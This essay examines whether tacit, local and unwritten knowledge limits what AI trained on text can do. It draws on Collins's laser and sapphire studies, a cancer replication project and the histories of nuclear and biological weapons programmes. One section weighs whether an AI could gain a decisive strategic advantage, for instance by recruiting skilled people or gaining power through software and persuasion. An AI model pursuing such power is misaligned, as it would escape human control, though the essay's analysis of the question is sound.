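# Tacit, local and unwritten knowledge as a limit on AI trained on text

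## What is the claim, and what kinds of knowledge does text leave out?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. Its opposite is codified knowledge, which people have recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code that others can read. Philosophers and sociologists of science developed the distinction with human learners in mind. It matters for artificial intelligence because the systems with the broadest knowledge acquired it mainly from text. If much of the knowledge that determines outcomes was never written down, a system trained on nearly everything written may be able to do less than its breadth of knowledge suggests.

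In the 1970s, for example, the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that American laboratories already had working. Written instructions existed, but Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had got some crucial part of the knowledge from personal contact (Thornton, 2013, *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*). One builder, Bob Harrison, knew that the leads from the top capacitors to the top electrodes had to be "short", but when he made them what he considered short, the laser did not work (Collins, 2010, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*). To get them short enough, he eventually had to hang the heavy capacitors upside down above the bench in a steel frame, so that their terminals sat almost against the electrode. People in the field only later treated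 the matter as electronics, identified the inductance of the leads (their resistance to a rapid change of current) as the crucial variable, and settled on a limit of eight inches.

A language model is in some ways an extreme version of the reader with the instructions. Developers gather a training corpus, a body of text and other data that can run to trillions of words, and cut it into short pieces called tokens. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of the corpus, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty based on the token that did come next (usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token) and shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this across the whole corpus. A function that predicts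 chemistry textbooks well has to capture some chemistry, and the same numbers have to work for contract law and Portuguese verse, so the model gains command of very many subjects. Developers usually go on to train the model on tasks, feedback and often images, and they may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Users can supply context, the information given to a model while it works, but most of what a model has about lasers still comes from what people wrote about them.

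### Knowing, telling and doing

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the problem its slogan in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi (1962) had already made the same point about cycling and swimming in *Tacit Knowing*. He explained that a skilled person attends to one thing by relying on awareness of many others, and cannot focus on those others at the same time. Polanyi thought that focusing on one of them destroys the meaning it had as part of the whole. Practised typists experience something similar when they start thinking about the keys and slow down.

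The slogan is less clear than it looks. Collins points out that the dictionary sense of "tacit" is "unspoken", whereas Polanyi meant what cannot be spoken, and arguments about tacit knowledge shift between the two meanings. Even cycling is a doubtful example of knowledge that cannot be spoken. Polanyi himself published a rule for staying upright: a rider who tips by an angle α should steer towards the side of the fall, on a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed. With gravity as the constant, a rider at five metres a second who tips by three degrees needs a curve with a radius of roughly fifty metres, or half that if the tip is six degrees. No human can cycle by doing this calculation, but a robot with faster reactions might, and Collins concluded that this aspect of cycling was "not quite so tacit after all".

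Thornton objects that a robot's success in one place cannot change what a human rider knows in another. He thinks Collins has switched from talking about knowledge to talking about the task. The objection seems right about knowledge, but the task is what matters for what AI can do, and people's way of performing it need not be the only way. A human reader's inability to use a written rule is therefore rather weak evidence that a machine cannot use it.

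The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing *that* something is so (that Turin is in Italy) and knowing *how* to do something (play the piano). He held that the second never reduces to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several of his arguments. One is that telling a stupid player of a game any set of truths would not make him a clever one: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Another is a regress. If doing anything intelligently required first considering the right proposition, then considering that proposition, which can itself be done well or badly, would require considering another one first, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. The usual reply, due to the philosopher Carl Ginet, is that people use facts without stopping to consider them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes,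 acting on the knowledge that this opens the door without having any sentence in mind.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, against Ryle, that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way you could swim yourself. But if an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too," the beginner can believe it and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the beginner has the fact in the wrong form and needs to grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics suspect that this phrase is just another name for Ryle's know-how, and Glick's *Practical modes of presentation* (2015) argues that it does not solve the difficulty. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) attributes the puzzlement to a false picture of facts as things that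 people merely contemplate. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) describes the 2001 account as highly contested, with later alternatives on both sides.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, it does not follow that text can teach people to swim. On their view, the instructor's sentence did state the relevant fact, but the beginner lacked a practical grasp of it. Their view would therefore remove the objection that skill is the wrong sort of thing for a sentence to state, but the practical obstacle would remain.

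In a later proposal, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese models the practical grasp of a task on a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest operations that a given system can already execute. On this view, instructions give know-how to a reader who can already perform the operations they are written in. A language model operates on text and code, so it may well be able to execute a written method for a proof or a program. It can't execute written advice on how hard to tighten a clamp unless someone connects it to equipment that can tighten one and register the result.

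### Collins's three kinds

Philosophers ask what sort of thing know-how is, but Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what stops people from telling it. He identifies three kinds, ordered by how hard each is to put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people happen to relate to one another. Some of it is secret. A laser scientist told Collins that he had always given visitors the truth and nothing but the truth, though not the whole truth. Some would cost too much to write out. An old warehouseman can walk to any part a customer describes but could not list where everything is. His firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but may decide that it is cheaper to keep him. Some goes unsaid because the expert misjudges what the learner already knows, or has never noticed that a habit matters. Any single piece of this knowledge can be made explicit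 if circumstances change, but in Collins's view all of it cannot be made explicit at once, since there will always be secrets, misjudgements and things that science has yet to notice.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in a person's body and brain. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Practice changes the rider's nerves and muscles, but the rider cannot describe the change. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based much of his criticism of AI on this kind of skill. Collins finds it less mysterious than Dreyfus did. He thinks the limits on how people cycle or type are facts about human bodies, and that a machine with a different body may do the same job by following explicit rules.

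Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a community holds and its members pick up by living in it. One example is knowing how to follow the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". The meaning of "too close" changes between a packed pavement and an empty one late at night. A further rule could say how to tell those circumstances apart, but it would need interpreting too, and nobody could finish the list of rules. Because the right action differs with the social setting, copying the visible behaviour does not help a newcomer. Collins held in 2010 that only actions of this type would stay beyond explicit statement for the foreseeable future, because building a machine that could perform them would first require a way to socialise it. He wrote that before anyone had trained a language model on a large share of what a society has written. Whether such training counts as partial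 socialisation is one of the harder questions in the subject.

### Four reasons for absence, and what would cure each

Collins's scheme is about what people can and do tell each other. It needs some rearranging for a system that learns from a corpus, because people may write something down but keep it out of the corpus, and because some information is easy to state but does not exist until after training ends.

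Somatic tacit knowledge, and at least some collective tacit knowledge, cannot be fully put into words, so no amount of writing will supply it. People learn it by practising alongside those who have it. The nearest equivalents for a machine are recorded demonstrations, sensors, and trial and error with real materials. Another option is to make the skill unnecessary. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) lists several ways difficult experiments become routine, including packaging the experiment as a "turnkey" method that needs no special touch.

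Much other knowledge could have been put into words but was not. If the expert kept it secret or the journal lacked space, someone can ask the expert, or pay the expert to write more. If the expert and the learner have different ideas of what is worth mentioning, asking works less well because the learner does not know the right question, but watching each other work usually reveals the gap. No interview can uncover a habit whose importance the expert has never noticed. Either the learner copies it without realizing, or someone finds out by experiment or theory why it matters, as happened with the laser's leads.

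Closed records hold information that someone has written down clearly enough to use, but in a document that is proprietary, classified or private. A trade secret that would be relational tacit knowledge if unwritten becomes a closed record once it is written in a restricted file. Access solves the problem, whether it comes through a licence, a purchase, a government order or theft. A model that receives the file, in its context or through fine-tuning, can use it like any other text.

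Finally, there is local knowledge, which is information about a particular place, time, person or organisation, usually held by the people on the spot. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on it. Some local knowledge lasts for years and could go into a file. But no corpus can contain knowledge that arises after the corpus is complete, such as which machine broke down this morning or what a customer has just changed her mind about. This knowledge is easy to put into words, but an AI needs a continuous connection to sensors, databases or a person who reports it, because the information soon goes out of date.

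One job can involve all four gaps. Suppose an AI system takes over from the warehouseman. It lacks his feel for a worn bearing, which he could not have described, and a catalogue of the shelves, which he could have dictated had anyone paid him to. It cannot see the supplier's price list, which is in the manager's locked cabinet, and it does not know that the pallet that arrived at nine o'clock is in the wrong bay. A camera on the shelves might find the pallet but would not show the price list, and the manager's key would not provide the feel for the bearing. "The AI lacks tacit knowledge" is therefore a poor diagnosis by itself, because the four gaps differ greatly in how much money and time they take to close.

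### The argument

The claim that missing knowledge limits AI can now be set out in steps.

1. Power over the world, meaning the ability to build, cure, manufacture, govern or defeat a rival, needs certain knowledge.
2. Much of that knowledge is absent from text.
3. What is absent cannot be inferred from the text that exists.
4. It cannot be acquired quickly by other means.
5. So breadth gained from text confers limited power.

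The second step uses the word "much", but the argument depends more on which knowledge is missing than on how much. For it to work, the missing knowledge has to include something that the task requires and that has no substitute. Harrison had nearly everything he needed, but a few inches of lead stopped him. A system could lack an enormous amount of knowledge, such as the layout of every warehouse on earth, and never need it.

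A reader may also be able to work out something that no text states. Textbooks explained inductance long before anyone built a TEA laser, so a reader who knew enough electronics and suspected that the leads were the problem might have calculated how short they had to be. It is much less certain that the reader would have suspected the leads, since indefinitely many other things might have been wrong. The third step depends on cases like this, and broad reading arguably weakens it, since a system that has read all the neighbouring subjects has more to infer from.

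"Quickly" needs a comparison. A laboratory can learn a technique by exchanging visits with another, and a firm can hire people who already have the skill. If an AI system can do the same, by hiring people, asking them, running experiments or obtaining records, then missing knowledge delays it. The argument then holds only if the delay is long compared with, for example, a rival's progress or the time people need to notice and respond.

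The conclusion has a modest and an ambitious form. The modest form is that a language model, or someone using it, can get less done than the model's knowledge of a subject suggests. The ambitious form is that missing knowledge would prevent an AI system from gaining a lead large enough to dominate the world, or at least slow it enough for others to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and some people who worry about advanced AI think a sufficiently capable system could gain one. Evidence for the modest form does not automatically support the ambitious one. A novice with a chatbot may fail in the laboratory for lack of manual skill, but a system that can recruit skilled people, or gain power through software and persuasion, does not need that skill itself. Conversely, a system could outdo every expert in written work and still depend, for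 each factory or weapon, on thousands of people who know things it does not.

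## What do laboratories know that their papers do not say?

Harrison's capacitor leads were one detail in a larger field study. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build a TEA laser spread from Canada to Britain. He recorded what each group had read, whom they had met and whether they got a laser working. Success was easy to recognise because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

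### The TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. At higher pressures electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc, but it has to spread evenly for the laser to work. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by firing very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. Each pulse ended before an arc could form, and the shorter path kept the voltage manageable. Origin had a version running early in 1968 but kept it classified until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler of the two main designs could build another in a few days.

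In the summer of 1971 Collins located the seven British groups, in two government laboratories and five university departments, by asking each group who else was working on the laser. He then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, searching grant applications and looking for papers that cited the original articles. He found no laboratory he had missed. Later he interviewed the North American groups that had passed the technique on.

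Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A journal article followed in June 1970, and by the time Collins wrote, a considerable literature existed, as well as preprints and internal reports. Several groups had tried to work from this material alone and failed. Those that succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period.

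Contact did not guarantee success either. Groups often came home from a visit, built a laser that failed, and had to go back or telephone again. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. One British laboratory bought a commercial laser after failing to build its own. Another group, which entered the field later, built what its members believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but they could not get it to work and gave up without finding out why.

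Part of the explanation is that nobody had written the articles as instructions. Collins thought the early ones did little more than claim priority, and some scientists told him those articles would have misled anyone trying to build the laser. A member of Origin admitted that what people published was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In 2021 Collins told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. The university groups also saw each other as rivals. They did not refuse visits outright, but they might show a visitor only part of the apparatus, or answer questions without volunteering anything more.

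Secrecy can't explain everything, though, because the source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder said he had four conflicting theories of how they worked. The clearest example concerns the curved electrodes of one design. The source laboratory handed over equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found them too difficult to make. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the struggling laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. It lacked only the knowledge that the precision did not matter, which its original informants apparently lacked too.

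### The quality factor of sapphire

The sapphire study looks more closely at what people pass on to each other when they work side by side. Collins based it on interviews and on watching experiments at Glasgow University in 1999.

The quality factor, or Q, of a solid measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. In symbols, Q = π*f*τ, where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Physicists who were designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q, since a material that rings with a very pure tone adds less noise at the frequencies where they expected a signal. For about twenty years a group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had been reporting values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech,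 Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, and until the summer of 1999 none of them got above about 5 × 10⁷. The small crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so by the formula the Moscow figure gives a τ of about 53 minutes and the Western one less than seven. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, but this seems to be a slip, since he also has experimenters measuring a high Q in about twenty minutes.)

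To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the ringing as it fades. Energy can leak through the thread, the clamp, the friction where thread touches crystal, and any remaining air. Each leak lowers the reading, and very little can raise it by accident. A low result might therefore mean poor technique or poor sapphire. Western physicists could not rule out that Moscow had special crystals developed for military purposes, and the Russians did nothing to resolve the question.

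In the summer of 1998 some of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it, without measuring a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. They carried on because they had watched him work and trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a further week they measured a Q above 10⁸. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so special Russian crystals could not explain the high Q. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

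Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on through this sort of contact, though he later settled on three. The first is concealed knowledge, which the expert chooses not to tell or the journal has no room for. The pumping time may be an example. The Glasgow group had been pumping for about two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, so he could fit in many more runs. A published report is unlikely to mention the vacuum in a trial run.

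Mismatched salience arises when the expert and the learner attend to different variables. The Glasgow group had hung its crystals on threads about as long as those planned for a full-scale detector. Checkhov made his as short as he could, because a short thread's natural frequencies are further apart, so one of them is less likely to match the crystal's and drain its energy. A 1985 book by Braginsky and two colleagues included a diagram of a very short suspension, but a reader could easily have assumed the drawing was schematic.

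Ostensive knowledge is what someone can convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting another person feel, but not through words or pictures. The Russians had written that the clamp mattered, and the Glasgow group learned how much by watching Checkhov make repeated tiny adjustments. Collins notes that no exact language exists for how much care to take. Grease raised a similar problem. Too little between thread and crystal made the thread stick and slip, and too much made the crystal wobble. The 1985 book had recommended a fatty film and suggested pork fat, but Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method, found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and started recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used. One of them told Collins that he judged the amount by looking at the band it left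 on the crystal.

Unrecognised knowledge is a habit whose importance the expert has not noticed. In an earlier version of the study, Collins gave the example of the varnish that Stradivarius passed on to his apprentices. He thought the choice of thread for the sapphire was partly unrecognised knowledge too. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and both sides were only gradually learning why the material mattered. The Glasgow leader suspected that silk allowed more leeway in the clamp because it is compressible.

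The fifth kind is uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, such as the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language without knowing how. This is the kind that most plausibly cannot be put into words, but Collins does not think any of it passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science.

The Glasgow group thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to be tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same figure, but Checkhov would vary the set-up for days before he believed it. His visits also convinced them that the high values were real, which gave them a reason to persist.

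The case does not isolate the effect of contact, because a bad crystal accounts for some of the failure between the visits and the Glasgow group was getting more practice all the time. Contact was also not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using a tungsten wire.

### Repeating 193 cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, provides the counts that Collins's cases lack. Its organisers tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each experiment, they read the paper and its supplementary files and tried to write a complete protocol. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that they could not do this for any of the 193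 without asking the original authors for clarification. Seventeen experiments needed a few clarifications, 77 needed "some", and 99 needed moderate, strong or extreme clarification.

Most of the missing details that Errington and colleagues list are routine, such as catalogue numbers for reagents, the density of the cells at a given step, how many cells to inject into each mouse, and on which days to take measurements. Getting them depended on the papers' authors. Errington and colleagues rated the authors extremely or very helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments. For 32 per cent, the authors declined to help, gave useless answers or did not reply. For six of the 53 papers, the authors never answered repeated requests. Longer lists of questions were only weakly associated with less help (the correlation was −0.20).

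The project completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Missing know-how was one reason it did not complete the other 143, but money and time also ran short, and some authors would not share materials. In one case the authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished more than a year later, so the team made its own. The finding that no paper was sufficient also reflects a strict standard, because the team wanted to follow the original closely enough for outside reviewers to accept the comparison in advance. A laboratory that only wanted to grow similar tumours could often choose its own cell density. For one experiment on prostate tumours, the replicating laboratory filled the gaps with its own standard approach.

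We can learn more about craft from what happened after the authors had answered. The team started 76 experiments with full protocols that reviewers had approved. Twenty-five ran without modification. The other 51 needed changes, and the team made all the necessary changes in only 21. In one experiment on mice, the tumour cells did not glow strongly enough for a camera to track the disease. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot to find a new schedule, and finished the experiment. In another, 80 per cent of the cells had to carry a particular gene before the main work could begin. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached the threshold and stopped. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 papers for which the team did not finish all the planned experiments, including four where work began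 but produced no experimental outcome.

Failures like these are harder to interpret than the failure of a copied laser. Everyone knew that Origin's laser worked, so a copy that failed had to be missing something. With the cancer experiments, Errington and colleagues could not tell whether the replicators had left out a step that the original laboratory performed without noticing, or whether the original procedure had never worked as the paper described.

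### Unsayable or merely unsaid?

Most of what these laboratories lacked can be put into words. Physics Today printed Collins's explanation of the laser leads in a few sentences. "Use a short thread" and "banister rail will do" are only a few words each, and the cancer papers mostly left out numbers and names. Some of the help with the lasers was given by telephone, where no one can demonstrate anything by hand. Papers could even convey part of Checkhov's patience. Collins proposed that experimenters report how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a new measurement takes them now, so that readers would know how long to persevere.

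Even a very full written account has its limits. By 1974 one journal had published unusually detailed instructions for building a TEA laser, with scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to follow them and first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. When Collins reported the attempt, he did not yet know whether it would succeed.

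The best candidates for knowledge that can't be put into words are how much grease to use, how far to polish a tungsten wire and how tight to make the clamp. Perhaps someone could measure the thickness of the grease, but the experimenters didn't need to, since each run gave them a value of Q and they could wipe the thread and try again. People can learn a skill like this by repetition even though it is hard to describe, as long as they have the apparatus and each attempt gives a clear result.

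The rest could be put into words, but it was not easily available, because nobody can write down that the leads matter until someone notices. Relational tacit knowledge also depends on circumstances, a feature of Collins's scheme that *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) examines. The same fact can be tacit in one laboratory and printed in another's manual, and its status can change within a few years. A training corpus should therefore contain much more of the craft behind an old technique than behind a new one. Collins expects science always to produce new unwritten craft, because each new experiment passes through a stage in which nobody fully understands it.

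The physicists Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that papers also almost never record what did not work, so a model trained on them learns little about dead ends, and a laboratory loses some of that knowledge whenever a postdoc leaves. They see no intrinsic barrier to writing much of it down, and suggest that AI tools could help by collating laboratory notebooks into guides to common failures. Competition discourages people from writing it down, as it did among the laser builders. Many scholars believe that some of it would still be impossible to describe, but Georgescu and Narayanamurti consider this unsettled.

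The examples are biased in two directions. It is hard to write a case study about knowledge that nobody has managed to express, so the published cases lean towards craft that someone eventually explained. This may make the part that cannot be put into words look smaller than it is. But the choice of experiments probably makes the overall gap between papers and practice look larger than it usually is. Collins warned that the TEA laser was untypical, because the field was so new that its scientists had not absorbed the relevant skills during their training. Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's cases and the conclusions he drew from them. The sapphire measurement was at the limit of what anyone could do, and the cancer project left out papers that reported only genomics, proteomics or high-throughput assays, where much of the work is probably more standardised. None of the three studies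 measured how often a competent laboratory succeeds with an ordinary, well-established method using only the written instructions.

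## Has missing know-how held back weapons programmes?

Governments have spent enormous sums trying to build weapons that a rival already had, sometimes working from better documents than the laser builders had. If unwritten knowledge limits strategic power, there should be evidence of it in these programmes.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that missing know-how has held back weapons programmes. Their article, "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), disputes the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. That view depends on knowledge lasting as long as the documents do. But if building a bomb also takes skills that people learn from one another, and those people die without training successors, whoever inherits the documents will have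 to repeat much of the original invention.

### What the designers reported

By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and some of them thought little remained except producing the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction). Eugene Wigner told Edward Teller that putting a bomb together after that would be "easy and obvious". The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 38 physicists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but many of the recruits worked on engineering problems that the physicists had assumed were simple practical matters.

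MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s, designers had programs of up to a million lines and the world's fastest computers, but they insisted that the programs only approximated reality and that someone had to judge when to trust them. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield was within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country ranged from about fifty to seventy. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up because "It's too dynamic."

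The interviewees had a motive for saying this. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and their case was stronger if their work depended on judgement formed by testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, denied the role of judgement. A more serious problem is that nearly all these designers had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error, while simpler and heavier weapons allow more error. The remark about the textbook is also ambiguous, because a subject can change too fast for a textbook even if all of it can be put into words.

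### Copying a working bomb

Later programmes offer a better test, because some had documents from an earlier one and some had people. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. No member of that team had worked at Los Alamos. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that Soviet scientists and engineers still "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They too meant to make a copy, but they ended up changing the design twice. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi give are approximate:

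| Country | Start | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

No later programme built a bomb faster than the original project, which is surprising if a description of the bomb was most of what anyone needed. But the table gives little support to the idea that personal contact matters most. Britain had the contact and took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, and as long as France, which had neither contact nor a design to copy. The priority each government gave its programme probably explains more. Stalin gave his programme everything it requested, while the British one struggled to get skilled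 staff released from other government work. All these countries also had to produce their own fissile material, so the dates don't show how long the design work alone would have taken.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede other evidence against a strong version of their view. As far as they could tell, every country's first test succeeded. The worst early failures were at Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore had deliberately chosen to try something different, so this was not a failure to copy. Of the four countries that moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had.

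Two more recent programmes fit their view better. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq had plenty of money, bought advanced equipment from Western companies and collected the open literature thoroughly, but after about fifteen years it had no bomb. A shortage of skilled people held it back, as did an Israeli air raid in 1981, which disabled the reactor that may have been its intended source of plutonium and left it with a harder route.

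Some of the knowledge that weapons programmes lacked may have been written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Manhattan Project might have needed only codified knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that nuclear physicists did not have. They think the history suggests it needed more than that, but historians had not written it with this question in mind. If they are wrong, some of what looked like missing skill was unfamiliarity with the literature of other fields, a limitation that language models trained on text from many fields do not share.

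Mackenzie and Spinardi therefore conclude less than their title suggests. They think that rebuilding an arsenal after a gap of perhaps two generations would take a large effort even with full records, possibly long enough for others to detect it. But the rebuilders would know that nuclear weapons could be made, and they could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that nothing in their research ruled out someone putting together a crude device "reasonably quickly" by taking short cuts. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to it.

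### Fogbank

The United States forgot how to make a part of one of its nuclear warheads, a classified material code-named Fogbank. The warhead, the W76, is carried on submarine-launched missiles. The factory that made Fogbank closed, and the process went unused for about 25 years. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, wanted more, it found that it had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* attributes this finding to the government's auditors.

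NNSA decided in 2000 to restart production of Fogbank, built a new facility and reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. In March 2007 NNSA's engineers thought they had succeeded, but the material had problems in the final tests. They found a workable method about a year and a half later, and the first refurbished warhead reached the Navy nearly a decade after the refurbishment programme began (the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* gives the chronology).

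One explanation for the trouble, given by the popular history site Historic Mysteries, is that modern cleaning of the ingredients removed an impurity that the material turned out to need. The site says that once the engineers understood the impurity, they could control the product better than the original makers had. If this is right, Fogbank is a costly instance of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, and neither complete records nor the retired staff could have supplied it.

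NNSA's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*) that the agency had not lost any crucial skills, though keeping experienced scientists was a continuing concern. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put much of the blame on management. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* found that NNSA had seen the risk and drawn up a plan to deal with it, then failed to carry the plan out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, concluded that the episode showed bad management, not a lack of expertise. Bad management and lost expertise are compatible explanations, since a badly managed organisation is more likely to let its experts retire without writing down what they know.

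In either case the loss was temporary. GAO put the overrun at $69 million, which is small for a nuclear weapons programme, and NNSA says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. GAO later found that the recipes for other warhead materials were poorly documented too (Nuclear Watch New Mexico, *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts*).

### The Nth Country Experiment

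In 1964, with China about to become the fifth nuclear power, the Livermore laboratory wanted to find out how far the open literature could take other countries towards a nuclear weapon. It recruited physicists who had just finished their doctorates and asked them to design one. D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden took part. They had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). They could read only unclassified publications, but they had computer support, and Livermore staff could run experiments for them using only techniques from the open literature. The physicists received security clearances because, under American law, whatever they invented would be secret from the moment they thought of it.

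After three person-years of work, the participants in the Nth Country Experiment had a design that the laboratory judged "credible". The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment"* (2003) recounts that the weapon, if built, would have had about the explosive force of the Hiroshima bomb. The organisers concluded that a government with limited resources could develop such a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), writes that the implication was that essentially no secrets were left in nuclear weapon design.

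The result is evidence against some of what the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi. Training someone to design a modern warhead may take ten years, but three newcomers with a library and a computer produced a plausible simple design in far less time. They had advantages that the wartime physicists lacked, including two decades of published research and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

However, the organisers had excluded engineering and fabrication from the start. The physicists did not have to obtain fissile material, shape it, make any component or work out why a part that was correct on paper kept coming out wrong. Livermore's verdict was based on experts' assessment of the design, which was never tested. Going from "could design" to "could develop" therefore relies on an assumption that the experiment did not test, and Los Alamos had needed its thousands of people for the work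 that came after design. The experiment shows that text was enough for the part of the job that consists mostly of reading and calculating.

### Biological weapons

Fissile material is scarce and hard to make, so it is difficult to tell how much missing skill held back nuclear programmes. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, so we might expect skill to matter more. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University argues that it does in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that she developed into a book. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for the book, and argues that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. She also examines the programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

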